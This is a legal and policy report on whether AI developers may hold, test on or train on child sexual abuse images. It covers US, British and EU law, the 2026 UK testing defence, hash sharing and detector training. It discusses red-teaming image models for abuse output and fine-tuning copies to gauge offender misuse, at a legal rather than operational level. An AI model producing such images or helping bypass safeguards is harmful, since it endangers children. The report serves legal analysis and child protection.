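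A research purpose might matter slightly more for synthetic images than for real ones, because a work with serious scientific value is not obscene. But the test concerns the value of the work itself, and a collection of synthetic abuse images does not obviously gain scientific value just because a laboratory trains a model on it.

The decision binds federal trial courts in three states, according to YAC News's *First Amendment protects possession of AI-generated child rape media* (2026). Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *7th Circuit affirms First Amendment bars criminal count* (2026) predicts that the case will reach the Supreme Court, and Calvert's *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* (2026) says that court should clarify the law. The usual 90 days for seeking Supreme Court review ended on 23 November, although the government could have obtained an extension or first asked the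 Seventh Circuit to rehear the case. No request for rehearing or further review appears to have become public by early December 2026.

### British law on images and written guidance

In Britain, the Protection of Children Act 1978 covers both indecent photographs of children and "pseudo-photographs", meaning images that appear to be photographs. A realistic AI-generated indecent image of a child is therefore illegal even if no real child was involved. A separate offence covers possession of some drawings and other non-photographic images.

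The most important part of the 1978 Act for a developer is the offence of "making" an image, which has a maximum sentence of 10 years. English courts treat downloading as making because it creates a new copy. In *R v Smith and Jayson* (2002), the Court of Appeal required a deliberate act, with knowledge that the image was or was likely to be an indecent image of a child. A general web crawl would not usually meet that test for any particular image, but copying a folder of files that a scan had already flagged probably would.

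Simple possession is a separate offence with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. A defendant who proves a legitimate reason for possessing the images has a defence. In *Atkins v DPP* (2000), which involved a university lecturer, the judges contrasted someone using research as a pretence with a genuine researcher who had no alternative to holding the images. Few developers could show that they had no alternative. The defence also doesn't apply to the offence of making an image, which includes downloading one, so a developer with a legitimate reason for possessing an image could still have committed an offence by downloading it, unless a separate exception applied.

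Section 69 of Britain's Serious Crime Act 2015 makes it a crime to possess "any item that contains advice or guidance about abusing children sexually", with a maximum sentence of three years. An "item" is anything in which information is recorded, so a text dataset can be one. Defendants can avoid conviction by proving a legitimate reason for having the material, or by showing that they had not read it and had no reason to suspect what it was. As with terrorist manuals, once a lab's filter has found such a document, the lab can no longer claim ignorance and must delete it or prove a legitimate reason for keeping it.

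The offence did not originally cover guidance on making AI images. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet reports that in 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse imagery, discovered guides to building image models from personal collections of abuse material. Section 75 of the Act will extend the offence to guidance on creating abuse images. This could include a red teamer's record of the prompts that made a model produce such images, and the company would then need to prove a legitimate reason for keeping the record.

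### Section 72 and image generators

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in England and Wales to make or adapt a thing "for use for creating, or facilitating the creation ..." child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. "Thing" includes a program, electronic information and a service, so model weights and the small add-on files that people use to customise image models can qualify. The maximum sentence is five years. Sections 73 and 74 create equivalent offences for Northern Ireland and Scotland.

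Section 72 was not in force on 25 August 2026, when the official text marked it as prospective and gave no start date. A developer relying on this needs to check whether a later commencement order has brought the section into force.

The main uncertainty is how broadly "made or adapted for use for" applies. Many general image models could produce an abuse image if someone bypassed their safeguards. The government says the offence targets people who optimise models for that purpose and will not criminalise AI developers. Courts would start with the words of the Act, which do not mention optimising, but a comparison with older law supports the government's reading. British law defines an offensive weapon partly as an article "made or adapted for use for causing injury". A flick knife meets that part of the definition, but an ordinary kitchen knife does not, even though it can kill someone.

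On that reading, section 72 does not cover a general-purpose model, but it does cover a version that an offender has fine-tuned on abuse imagery. It probably does not cover a model that a developer trained on abuse images so that it would refuse to make them, since the developer did not make the model to generate such images. The developer would still have broken the older laws when it collected the images.

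Testing, by contrast, can fall under section 72. If a safety team fine-tunes its own image model to produce abuse images, to find out how easily an offender could do the same, it has adapted a model for exactly the use that the section describes, whatever its motive. The team would need one of the Act's defences, which cover crime prevention, the intelligence services and work for Ofcom, or the separate testing defence that ministers can create by regulation.

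A person who possesses or supplies a generator has a defence if they did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect, but the Act does not extend that defence to making or adapting one. A website that hosts users' models can avoid liability by removing an illegal one promptly after learning of it. If a company commits the offence with a director's consent or connivance, the director is guilty as well. The offence covers British companies that act abroad, so one could not avoid liability by moving the work to an overseas data centre.

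### EU law

The EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse requires member states to punish intentional possession of abuse images. Its definition of these images includes realistic images of children who do not exist, although states may exempt some material that a person produces and keeps only for private use. The directive applies to conduct "without right", so national law has some room to authorise particular work.

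Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has also banned AI systems used to produce child sexual abuse material, as part of a wider ban on "nudification" apps that create sexual images of people without consent. Companies that break the Act's prohibitions risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban concerns what AI systems produce and does not permit developers to hold abuse images to prevent that output, so national possession laws still determine what can be in the dataset.

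### Links, hashes, deleted images and weights

American law defines a visual depiction to include stored data "capable of conversion into a visual image". British law uses almost the same wording for photographs and pseudo-photographs. These definitions were meant to cover ordinary image files, which are only numbers until software displays them. They are also the natural starting point for deciding whether the law covers objects that are not obviously pictures.

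A dataset of links such as LAION-5B contains web addresses but no picture data, so a person who holds it does not possess the images. But software that downloads the pictures creates copies, and an employee who opens a suspicious link to check it may be accessing an image with intent to view it, which section 2252A also forbids. Knowingly sharing a link to abuse material can be a separate crime, and federal prosecutors have charged members of closed forums with advertising such material.

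Hashes are safer to hold. A standard cryptographic hash cannot be turned back into the picture, and child protection groups share lists of them with companies so that the companies don't need the images. Some hashes are designed to also match edited copies, and these keep a little visual information. In 2021 the researcher Anish Athalye showed that a neural network could turn hashes from PhotoDNA, a widely used system of this kind, into blurry thumbnails. The legal definition might cover such a hash if read literally. That reading would outlaw one of the main tools for finding abuse images, and no prosecutor appears to have pursued it.

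Deleting an image after training does not undo the offence if the developer knew about the image while it held it. A developer that learned about the image only after every copy had gone never knowingly possessed it. In cases between these two, courts look at whether the person could still reach the file. The English Court of Appeal held in *R v Porter* (2006) that people do not possess deleted images they can no longer retrieve. A company can still retrieve images from accessible backups, so it needs to delete those copies too, after meeting any duty to report and preserve.

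Leftover traces of files can also prove earlier possession. Casemine's *Establishing Knowing Possession of Child Pornography Through Cached Thumbnails and Circumstantial Evidence* discusses a 2025 Seventh Circuit case in which probation officers found 75 thumbnails in a flip phone's cache. The defendant argued that files in an inaccessible cache could not show knowing possession. An AI company's download log or stored list of hashes could similarly show what a deleted dataset contained, and internal messages could show who knew about it.

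Model weights are the hardest case. Image models sometimes memorise training pictures. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 350,000 of the most heavily duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data and recovered about 100 near-copies from the model. If a model had memorised an abuse photograph, a prosecutor could argue that the weights are like a compressed file, which the prompt opens, and are therefore data "capable of conversion" into that photograph.

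There are good reasons to doubt that this covers models generally. The same weights can produce countless pictures that nobody put into them, and the broad reading could make many ordinary image generators count as illegal images. The British government also evidently did not read the 1978 Act that way. It introduced section 72 because it believed that even models fine-tuned on abuse imagery were not illegal. In 2024, Pfefferkorn suggested that Congress pass a narrow law on models trained on real abuse images, which would hardly be necessary if possessing the weights were already clearly a crime.

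The prosecution's case would be strongest if a developer kept a model knowing that a certain prompt reliably reproduced a particular abuse photograph. Even then, the developer could argue that it possessed a program and not a picture. It would lose that argument as soon as someone ran the prompt, because the output would be an illegal image. No court appears to have decided whether possessing such a model counts as possessing the image.

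### The suits against xAI and Stability AI

Civil suits may bring some of these questions to court before any prosecution does. In August 2026, YAC News reported a class action alleging that Elon Musk's company xAI trained its Grok model on real child abuse material. The allegation is unproven, and the plaintiffs would need evidence about the training data, such as download records or matches between the dataset and hashes of known images.

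Early in 2026, people caused a public outcry by using Grok to make sexualised pictures of women and children from ordinary photographs. Such output would be weak evidence that Grok had trained on abuse images, because an image generator can produce unsafe pictures even after training on filtered data, as Friedrich and colleagues found.

Plaintiffs also sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, in 2026. Early versions of that model trained on pictures gathered through LAION-5B, which gives claims about abuse images in the training data a more specific starting point. Plaintiffs would still have to prove that the model trained on such images, because a suspect link may have been dead when the developer tried to download the picture, or a filter may have removed the file before training. A plaintiff who says that a model trained on images of her own abuse would also have to show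 that the training data included those images.

Knowledge is likely to be the central dispute in any claim based on the possession offences. Under section 2255 of title 18, a person victimised as a child through one of those offences can sue for $150,000 without proving financial loss. The two girls in *Doe v. Boland* won their award under that section. But the plaintiff has to prove the underlying offence, so she would have to show that the company knew there was an abuse image among its billions of files, or deliberately avoided finding out.

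## Legal exceptions for handling illegal material, and whether they cover training

The law makes exceptions that let police officers, courts and a few charities handle child abuse images. In 2026 Britain gave ministers the power to create another exception, for people who test whether AI models can produce such images. That power probably does not extend to training a model on the images. US federal law does not clearly protect even the testing.

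### The four parts of an exception

An authorised-purpose exception allows conduct that would otherwise be a crime when it is done for an approved purpose. It defines who may act, for what purpose, under what conditions, and under whose supervision. The table compares three exceptions that an AI developer might try to use.

| Exception | Who may act | Purpose | Conditions | Who supervises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
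| British crime-prevention defence to "making" an image | Anyone | Preventing, detecting or investigating crime, or criminal proceedings | Making the image was necessary | A court, afterwards |
| US defence for fewer than three images | Anyone | Destroying or reporting the images | Prompt action in good faith, with nobody else seeing them | A court, afterwards |
| British testing defence, once regulations create it | People a minister has authorised | Testing whether technology can produce illegal material | Ministers will set them | The minister |

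The British crime-prevention defence, in section 1B of the Protection of Children Act 1978, looks like the most promising exception for training. A developer could argue that training a model to recognise abuse images, or to refuse to make them, prevents crime. But the developer would have to prove that it needed to copy the images, which is difficult if other methods might have worked. Prosecutors and police chiefs have published a memorandum on how they apply the defence to people who run networks, but it mainly covers finding and reporting images. A developer that trained on the images would not find out whether the defence applied until after it was charged.

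The new offence on image generators has its own crime-prevention defence, which does not include the word "necessary". It would protect someone who built a generator to investigate crime, but not excuse them for collecting the abuse images used to build it.

### What section 111 permits

Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which came into force on 29 June 2026, lets ministers make regulations that give a defence to authorised people who carry out "technology testing activities". Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations. No regulations under section 111 and no list of authorised testers had come to light by early December 2026. Without regulations, a company that carries out such tests on an image model runs the same legal risk as before the Act.

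The defence can apply to the offences listed in section 112, which include making, sharing and possessing indecent photographs of children, possessing guidance on abusing them, and the image-generator offence. The list also covers extreme pornography and some offences involving intimate images of adults. The government's first version of the power dealt only with abuse images, and Hanson explained that the wider version would also allow tests of whether a model gives advice on grooming. This matters to chatbot developers because a chatbot that fails such a test may have written a document that is illegal to possess.

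The list does not include terrorism offences or offences of stirring up hatred. A lab that keeps an attack manual to test its model would therefore still need a reasonable excuse under the Terrorism Act.

The government intends to authorise only "a small number of organisations" as testers, according to *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, a post by its AI Security Institute. Parliament will vote on the regulations but not on who receives an authorisation. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* justifies this by saying that choosing testers is "essentially a contractual or regulatory process" and that ministers may need to change the list quickly. Lord Davies, the opposition's spokesman in the House of Lords, supported the power on the condition that testers remained "strictly authorised", according to the official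 record, Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025).

Ministers have not yet announced detailed conditions. AISI and the Home Office plan to consult industry, police, academics and child safety organisations on how to prevent leaks, limit what testers may do and protect staff wellbeing. The regulations can also require testers to pay fees and make breaking a condition an offence punishable by a fine. The Act leaves open whether a tester who breaks a condition also loses the defence. If so, a careless tester could face prosecution for making abuse images.

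Supervision is the least developed part of the scheme. Hanson promised the Lords "rigorous oversight", but sections 111 and 112 do not provide for an independent inspector. The minister who authorises a tester can also set the conditions and withdraw the authorisation. The UK Government acknowledges that the tester may be an official in the Home Office or another department, in which case the government would be supervising itself.

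### Could training count as testing?

Whether training is covered depends on how section 111 defines technology testing activities. These are activities carried out "in the course of, or in connection with, testing technology", either to investigate whether the technology may have been made or adapted to create prohibited material, or to test whether someone could use it to create such material. Both purposes concern what the technology can do or was built to do.

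Prompting a model for an abuse image clearly falls within the power. Saving the image long enough to examine it and showing it to a colleague who has to confirm the result probably do too. The final version of the power does not expressly mention retaining information, as an earlier version did, but the phrase "in connection with" is broad enough to cover keeping a record of the test.

A defence for testing almost certainly does not cover pretraining a model on abuse images to make it safer, because a developer can test whether a model produces such images without having trained it on any. If a plan to test the model later were enough to connect the training with a test, the defence would permit almost any training, since developers test nearly all their models.

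Some training is harder to distinguish from testing. When a tester fine-tunes a copy of a model to see how easily an offender could adapt it, they are testing whether someone could use the model to create abuse images. Section 112 gives some support to the argument that an authorisation could cover this, because it lists the whole image-generator offence, which includes adapting a model, but only selected parts of the 1978 Act's main offence. However, a tester may be able to show the weakness by fine-tuning on lawful pictures, and an authorisation's conditions could require that. Such training also has the opposite aim to safety-motivated inclusion, since the tester deliberately makes a copy of the model more dangerous and should delete it afterwards.

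A developer might also want to repair a model by using the illegal images from a failed test as examples of what not to produce. Ministers' descriptions of the defence seem to allow this. In Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), Hanson says the defence could help a company "identify weaknesses and design out harmful outputs". In a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the technology minister Kanishka Narayan says developers will be able to "directly test for and address vulnerabilities".

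Since *Pepper v Hart* (1992), British courts have been able to consult a minister's clear statements to Parliament when an Act is ambiguous. Neither minister said that a developer could train on the images. A company can address a vulnerability without doing so, for example by blocking certain prompts or retraining the model on lawful data. The UK Government also complained that developers could not "verify the effectiveness of any interventions", but testing the model again after a repair would solve that problem. The defence therefore probably covers the tests before and after a repair, but not a repair that uses illegal images as training data.

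Training detectors raises a similar problem. A company testing a model that produces thousands of images may want software to sort them so that staff view fewer. Training a classifier on some of the images for that purpose is arguably connected with the test. If the company then used the classifier to screen its customers' pictures, it would be running a safety product rather than testing a model. It would need to know before training whether its authorisation allowed both uses.

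Ministers could settle some of these borderline cases in the regulations or in the conditions of an authorisation, but they could not authorise pretraining. They can add offences to the list in section 112, but neither section lets them change the definition of testing. Parliament would have to pass new legislation to allow developers to train on abuse images for safety.

### Testing under American law

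A British authorisation would not protect a company from prosecution in the United States. If an authorised tester in London ran a model in a Virginia data centre, the tester would be creating any images in Virginia, where US federal law applies. Most of the largest AI developers are American, so the lack of a federal exception limits what the British one can achieve.

Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, reported that no federal law protected companies or researchers who test whether models can produce this material. In the article, Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who published an analysis of the law on synthetic images in 2024, argues that a tester who gets a model to produce an abuse image may have committed a crime, and can hardly claim not to have known about an image they asked for. She says testers work "with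 one hand tied behind their backs", while offenders try whatever they like. In her view, the law discourages the people most likely to report and fix a weakness.

The risk can have this effect even if no one is prosecuted. Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse, advises developers to test their models in this way. But David Rust-Smith, an engineer there, told Mithani that Thorn would do more of this testing itself if it knew which parts were legally risky. AISI likewise reports that most companies have relied on "indirect and imperfect methods".

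One indirect method is to check whether a model can depict children and whether it can depict adult nudity. Thorn believes that a model capable of both can combine them. This test is lawful, but it shows only that the model has both capabilities, not whether its safeguards would stop a determined user from combining them.

Some states have tried to help. Arkansas's law on possessing abuse material, for example, has an exception for adversarial testing (red teaming). The exception can prevent a conviction under Arkansas law, but a company that relies on it could still face federal charges, because a state cannot grant a defence to those. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Gamble v. United States* (2019) that a state and the federal government may each prosecute the same conduct under their own laws. The exception may also not help if the company's servers are in another state. Because it is for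 testing, it would not obviously cover training even under Arkansas law.

Pfefferkorn's preferred solution is a narrow safe harbour passed by Congress, meaning a rule that protects people from liability if they act for a stated purpose and under stated conditions. Other solutions would be quicker but weaker:

- The Justice Department could announce that it will not prosecute good-faith testers. In 2022 it adopted a similar policy for security researchers who might otherwise break the main federal hacking law. It could withdraw the policy at any time, and the policy would not bind state prosecutors or prevent private lawsuits.
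- The president could issue an executive order, but a successor could revoke it. President Trump revoked President Biden's AI orders within days of taking office.
- A company could make a private agreement with the Justice Department. This would not work for the many smaller developers and researchers who would each need one.

In 2024, Congress easily passed a related law that lengthened the period for preserving reported images. It passed the Senate unanimously and the House by voice vote. Pfefferkorn recommends a similarly short bill to create a safe harbour. The main political obstacle she has met is the view that this would help large technology companies when Congress ought to be punishing them. But those companies serve tens of millions of people a day, who bear the risk if nobody tests the models properly.

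Her proposal would not permit training even if Congress adopted it. One reason for a testing exception is that a test can produce an image without using a photograph of a real victim. That reason would not apply to a training set of abuse photographs, which would show real victims.

### The case for extending exceptions to training

The need is clearest for detectors, which have to learn from examples to find the new, unfingerprinted images covered by the Ofcom rules that Martin describes. Access rules prevent Thorn's engineers from inspecting the relevant images when a model performs badly, so they have to wait for feedback from partners authorised to store and review the material. Rust-Smith says this "limits the velocity" of the work.

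This is a good reason to improve access, but not to let every developer keep its own collection. Thorn builds models under the present arrangement, though more slowly. An exception could allow a few vetted engineers to work inside an authorised partner's facility, which would remove much of the delay without creating another collection.

For image generators, supporters of an exception can argue that removing data is not enough. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani about preliminary results from a model trained on data from which about 94 percent of the images of a concept, such as children, had been removed. Her team could still get it to produce a picture of a child wearing glasses. If a model can still produce what a filter removed, developers may need to train it against generating abuse images, and some methods require examples of what the model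 should avoid.

Glarou and Jaggi's method, for example, used the removed documents to make their contents harder to relearn. If a version for images worked, it might make it harder for offenders to fine-tune a published model on abuse material. Nobody can lawfully test whether real abuse images would make such a method more effective, so researchers cannot gather evidence that might justify changing the law.

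That is the most serious argument for an exception, but researchers can do a lot before they need one. An image researcher could begin with a lawful stand-in, such as adult nudity, as Glarou and Jaggi did with medicine. If the method failed on the stand-in, there would be little reason to try it on abuse images. If it worked, the researcher could test whether the protection carried over to abuse images, which would require permission to test on them but not to train on them. The researcher would have a strong case for training on abuse images only if the protection failed to carry over and there was a specific reason to think that real images would fix this.

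Redmiles's result also weakens the case for an exception in one respect. A generator that can combine lawful elements into an illegal picture did not need illegal pictures to learn how, so it may be possible to build a defence against it without them.

### The case against

Mithani reports a fear that offenders would exploit a legal exception by posing as trust-and-safety workers, the staff who deal with harmful content for online platforms. Pfefferkorn proposes protecting only people whom a particular company employs or has under contract. The British approach of authorising testers in advance is stricter, because an offender cannot invent a research purpose after being caught.

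Neither approach fully deals with a dishonest employee, and training makes that problem worse. An employee with access to a training set could copy a collection of real abuse material, while one who abuses permission to test can obtain only what the model can produce.

Training also creates more copies of the material than testing does. A tester can often delete an image as soon as the result is recorded, but a training run usually copies its data to several machines, and further copies may survive in caches and backups. Because each copy of an abuse photograph harms the child further, a training exception would have to limit copying much more tightly than a testing exception does.

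A developer could send its code to a secure facility that already holds the illegal images, train the model there, and take away only the finished weights. This is a reasonable solution for a detector, which is not designed to generate pictures. It is much less secure for an image generator, because anyone who received the weights might be able to extract a memorised photograph of a victim.

The strongest objection to including generators in an exception is that developers have substitutes for abuse images. Friedrich and colleagues' image generator became less safe when they trained it on more unsafe images, and no experiment has shown that abuse images provide a benefit that lawful data could not. On present evidence, there is a case for a narrow exception that lets vetted people train detectors inside an authorised facility, but not for one that lets developers train generators on abuse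 images.

### After a failed test

Suppose ministers make the regulations, and an authorised company finds that certain prompts make its model produce abuse images. The company can delay the release, block the prompts, screen the output or retrain the model on lawful data, and then test it again. It probably cannot add the images to its training data, even though it made them lawfully and already has them.

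Companies may not have to test their models at all. In the House of Lords in March 2026, Baroness Kidron objected that the new defence was "permission, not obligation" (Hansard, *Crime and Policing Bill*, 2026). Her amendment would have required companies to assess whether their models could create abuse images and, within 14 days, to reduce any risk they found. The minister asked her to withdraw it in favour of a government proposal to bring more AI services under the Online Safety Act. A deadline like hers would make the distinction between testing and training matter more, because a company would have two weeks to fix a fault without being able to train on the images that revealed it.

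A company that runs the model on its own servers could probably meet such a deadline by blocking prompts and screening output, but a developer that publishes its weights could not rely on those measures. AISI warns that checks before release cannot fully prevent misuse, particularly of models that people run on their own computers. These models need protection in the weights that survives fine-tuning. Permission to test would let researchers measure whether it survives, but they would still have to build it from lawful material.

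## How trust-and-safety teams hold harmful material

Online platforms have long had to find and remove illegal material without building collections of it. Their trust-and-safety teams usually leave the original files with a few authorised organisations and work with fingerprints or detectors instead. An AI developer can copy most of these arrangements when it builds a filter or a detector. They are much less useful for training a generative model, because the model may be able to reproduce the material.

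### Fingerprints of known abuse images

In the United States, companies report the abuse images they find to NCMEC, whose analysts label files with details such as the child's estimated age range. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, analysts review an image or video at least three times to confirm that it is CSAM before they add its hash to a shared list. Companies that choose to use the list can remove and report matching files on their systems. At the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies.

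Under 18 U.S.C. § 2258C, NCMEC may give companies these hashes, but not the images themselves, "for the sole and exclusive purpose" of letting them stop the online sexual exploitation of children. An AI developer can use hashes to check a dataset before training, as Amazon has done. The developer could not safely use hashes to select abuse images for training, because the possession laws would still apply.

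The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) does similar work in Britain. IWF's *All-time hash data* gives a total of 3,224,085 hashes at the end of 2025, and 54 member organisations subscribed to its hash list that year. A person grades every image for severity, and a separate team checks the grading. IWF also exchanges data with the police's Child Abuse Image Database, which helps with pictures of 16- and 17-year-olds, whose age an analyst often cannot judge by eye. If the police have already identified the victim, the analyst can be certain the picture is illegal.

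Clearing houses also share hashes with each other. American companies can receive IWF's hashes through NCMEC under a data sharing agreement (IWF, *Landmark data sharing agreement to help safeguard victims of sexual abuse imagery*, 2019). Companies share their own hashes through a separate list. According to Thorn's *Eliminating child sexual abuse material*, that list grew out of a platform that Thorn started in 2012 and handed to NCMEC in 2014.

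Sometimes even the clearing house does not need a copy of the image. NCMEC's Take It Down service is for people who fear that someone may share a sexual image of them from before they turned 18. Software on the person's device computes the image's hash, and only the hash goes to NCMEC and the participating platforms. In 2025 people used the service for more than 273,000 images and videos.

Hashes also reduce how often staff have to look at abuse, because software can recognise copies of a file once an analyst has labelled it. Companies sent NCMEC 55.7 million images and videos in 2025, but only about 21.2 million were unique. Fewer viewings also matter to victims. NCMEC's *Child Sexual Abuse Material* cites a survey in which 67 percent of survivors said the distribution of their images affected them differently from the abuse itself, because the distribution never ends.

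### The shared database for terrorist content

Technology companies founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017. In most countries they can legally keep copies of terrorist videos, so they do not need a clearing house to hold the files. Each company keeps or deletes its own files and shares only the hashes.

GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) describes how members share hashes of terrorist videos. When a member finds such a video on its service, it computes a hash and checks whether the video meets the group's shared criteria. If so, it adds the hash to the database with a label, such as one for glorifying a terrorist act. It shares no user data. If someone uploads the video to another member's service, software there finds the match and flags the upload for a human reviewer. The second company then applies its own rules, so a match does not automatically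 lead to removal. Only GIFCT and members that have completed an information-sharing agreement can use the database, and they must follow a code of conduct.

At the end of 2025, the database held about 2.4 million hashes of about 408,000 distinct items, probably in part because people edit and re-upload the same videos. The Christchurch mosque attack alone accounts for 90,772 hashes.

GIFCT's hash-sharing database has weaker checks than NCMEC's or IWF's. Members other than the contributor had given feedback on only about 2 percent of the hashes, although nearly all of that feedback agreed with the original label. Privacy law also limits how long companies can keep the underlying files, and some members remove a hash once they no longer have the file because they could not check a disputed label against it. GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* describes how START, an outside terrorism research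 centre, helped draw up recommendations to make the database more accurate and transparent.

The database would do little to help a developer clean a text dataset. Only about 200 of its distinct items are documents, and a hash of a document generally stops matching once someone rewords it, so a developer needs a classifier to find extremist text in a web crawl. Anthropic joined GIFCT in 2025, but GIFCT does not list the company among the members that use the database or are connecting to it. Those members mainly check what their users upload.

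### Training detectors for new abuse images

*Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to build a detector for new abuse images, which hash matching misses. Developers can train it on confirmed abuse images, or combine models trained on lawful material, usually one that recognises nudity and one that estimates age. The first method can catch some images that the second misses, for example when the child's face is hidden or there is no explicit nudity.

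Thorn uses the first method. Thorn's *Introducing Safer Predict* says that partners including NCMEC supply the confirmed images. Safe Online's *AI CSAM Classifier* says that a platform's moderators also help improve the detector when they confirm that a flagged image is abuse.

Some researchers would allow less access than this. *Seeing without Looking* (Laranjeira, Macedo and colleagues, 2022) argues that only law enforcement should ever possess such images. British practice is hard to establish from public sources. *Minimizing Risk Through Minimizing Model-Data Interaction* (Coelho, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 government document as prohibiting anyone, even the police, from training models on the Child Abuse Image Database. Yet Roke's *Vigil AI* advertises a detector "built upon" that database. The rules may have changed, or the government may have made an exception for this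 product.

Australian police and researchers at Monash University found a way to train detectors without letting the researchers see the images. Rolan, Dalins and Wilson (2022), in *The Data Airlock*, describe the procedure:

1. Police staff label the images and load them onto encrypted storage on site.
2. A researcher uploads training code through a website.
3. A police data scientist reads the code to make sure that it will not copy images out, and signs it digitally on a separate system.
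4. The secure computer checks the signature, obtains one-time access to the images and runs the code in an isolated workspace.
5. When the job ends, the system disconnects the images and destroys the temporary workspace.
6. Police staff inspect the results for leaked data before releasing them to the researcher.

The main drawback is that researchers cannot easily spot a damaged file or a wrong label. The system also protects only the data, so the police relied on the researchers not to share the trained detectors. That was reasonable for a small project whose detectors were for police use.

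In *Classifying by Proxy*, Ernesto, Caetano and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce how much of a detector has to be trained on abuse images. They applied seven existing tools, which analyse features such as nudity, body position, objects, rooms and age, to a collection of 2,138 images held by Brazil's Federal Police. Of these images, 836 show abuse, and only researchers who belonged to the police could access the collection. The tools turned each image into a list of numbers, and the researchers trained a small final model on those numbers to identify abuse. Others can freely use the seven tools, but the researchers withheld the final model because it was trained on data from abuse images.

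The best version of the detector found 84 percent of the abuse images among pictures not used in training, and wrongly flagged about 10 percent of the others. The detector could help police sort through a seized hard drive, but it would not be accurate enough to scan a large platform. If one upload in 10,000 were an abuse image, a million uploads would contain 100. The detector would find 84 of these and also flag about 100,000 lawful pictures, which someone would have to review.

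The collection may also make the detector look better than it is. It contains only 286 pictures of adult pornography, and in a preliminary test the nudity tool did almost as well alone as combined with other tools. A police expert noticed that this tool grouped girls in swimwear, but not boys, close to adult pornography. A detector that relies on it might therefore wrongly flag innocent family photographs of girls more often.

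Avoiding abuse images entirely has so far made detectors less accurate. Coelho and colleagues built a detector that recognises types of indoor scene, and trained none of its weights on abuse images. Ernesto and colleagues report that it found 91 percent of the abuse images in the same police collection, but that about four in ten of the pictures it flagged were not abuse images.

Outsiders can rarely make such comparisons for commercial detectors. François and colleagues say a platform's engineers usually cannot find out which training method a supplier used. They propose that NCMEC or IWF keep a secure set of test images, run suppliers' detectors on it and return only the scores. Developers of image generators could use the same arrangement to test the filters that clean their training data.

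### Childhood photographs given with consent

A detector also needs pictures of children who are not being abused, and researchers have often taken these from existing datasets or the web without asking the people in them. Monash University and the Australian Federal Police (AFP) set up My Pictures Matter to collect such pictures with consent. The project, described in Monash University's *Crowdsourcing to combat child abuse*, invites adults to contribute photographs of themselves as children. The researchers use the pictures to train models to recognise children in safe situations, which should help other software identify unsafe ones.

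The university holds the collection and removes identifying details. According to the AFP, police who use the collection must meet the same transparency and accountability requirements as the other researchers, and contributors can withdraw their photographs later. A withdrawn photograph is simple to remove from the dataset, but if a model has already trained on it, the developer would have to retrain the model or accept that the photograph may still influence it.

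Consent solves only part of the problem, because ordinary childhood photographs can teach a model what children look like but not what abuse looks like. A detector built from them needs another source for that, perhaps a nudity model trained on pictures of adults. If the same photographs were used to train an image generator, they could add to the risk that it combines children with adult nudity. Contributors who agreed to help the police find abuse have not agreed to have their photographs used to train an image generator.

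Synthetic pictures are another possible substitute, but according to UK government research on online safety technology, a developer who generates them could create CSAM by accident. The same research covers federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. This limits copying, but each organisation still needs the right to hold its own data.

### What the work does to people

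Someone usually has to look at harmful material before software can recognise it. In January 2023 the journalist Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* on workers in Kenya who had labelled text for OpenAI, which wanted a detector to filter ChatGPT's training data and answers. The workers, employed by the outsourcing company Sama, read passages describing child sexual abuse, murder, suicide and torture, and took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. Some said they read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, though Sama put the figure at 70. Workers also said the counselling did not help and that pressure to be productive left little time for it.

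Sama had also begun collecting images for OpenAI. According to Sama's records, some of the images it delivered were in a category that OpenAI used for child sexual abuse. OpenAI said that it had never wanted such images and had not opened them, and it blamed a miscommunication. Sama then ended its work for OpenAI eight months early. A contractor that collects harmful examples therefore needs to know what it must not collect as well as what the client wants.

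The main lawsuits in Kenya concern people who moderated Facebook posts for Sama. More than 180 of them sued Meta and its contractors in 2023, and in 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal held that Meta could be sued there. Medical reports filed in the case include diagnoses of post-traumatic stress disorder for more than 140 moderators. Because these moderators were suing, the figure is not a measure of how common the disorder is among moderators generally. In the United States, Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to settle a similar claim.

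A broader survey of moderators, published by Ruth Spence and colleagues in 2024, found that more than a quarter had moderate to severe psychological distress. Those who saw disturbing material more often reported more distress. The survey questioned people only once, so it cannot prove that the material caused the distress, but the pattern is consistent with that explanation. Moderators with supportive colleagues reported better wellbeing.

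In a 2019 experiment with working reviewers at Google, Sowmya Karunakaran and Rashmi Ramakrishnan found that showing images in greyscale reduced their emotional impact, but fully blurring them made the work difficult. *Artificial intelligence and child sexual abuse* (2025), from the Australian Institute of Criminology, suggests that AI tools may reduce the psychological risk to investigators. These tools cannot remove the risk completely while people still have to confirm each new abuse image, as they do at the IWF.

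When the material is lawful text, developers can spare people much of the reading by having an AI model label it, as Mendu and colleagues did. Someone still has to check a sample, and keeping harmful text for safety training can require more checking than deleting it. A developer who deletes every suspicious page can tolerate many labeling mistakes, but one who adds warnings or commentary needs to know which pages are actually harmful, or the model will learn from wrong labels.

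### Which practices carry over to model training

The same practices recur across these arrangements, but they do not all protect people equally well when the product is a generative model.

| Practice | Example | When a developer trains a generative model |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of duties | Police hold the images and check code that researchers write | Works while the developer prepares and stores the data |
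| Smallest necessary copy | Platforms receive hashes and not abuse images | Conflicts with methods that need a large amount of harmful material |
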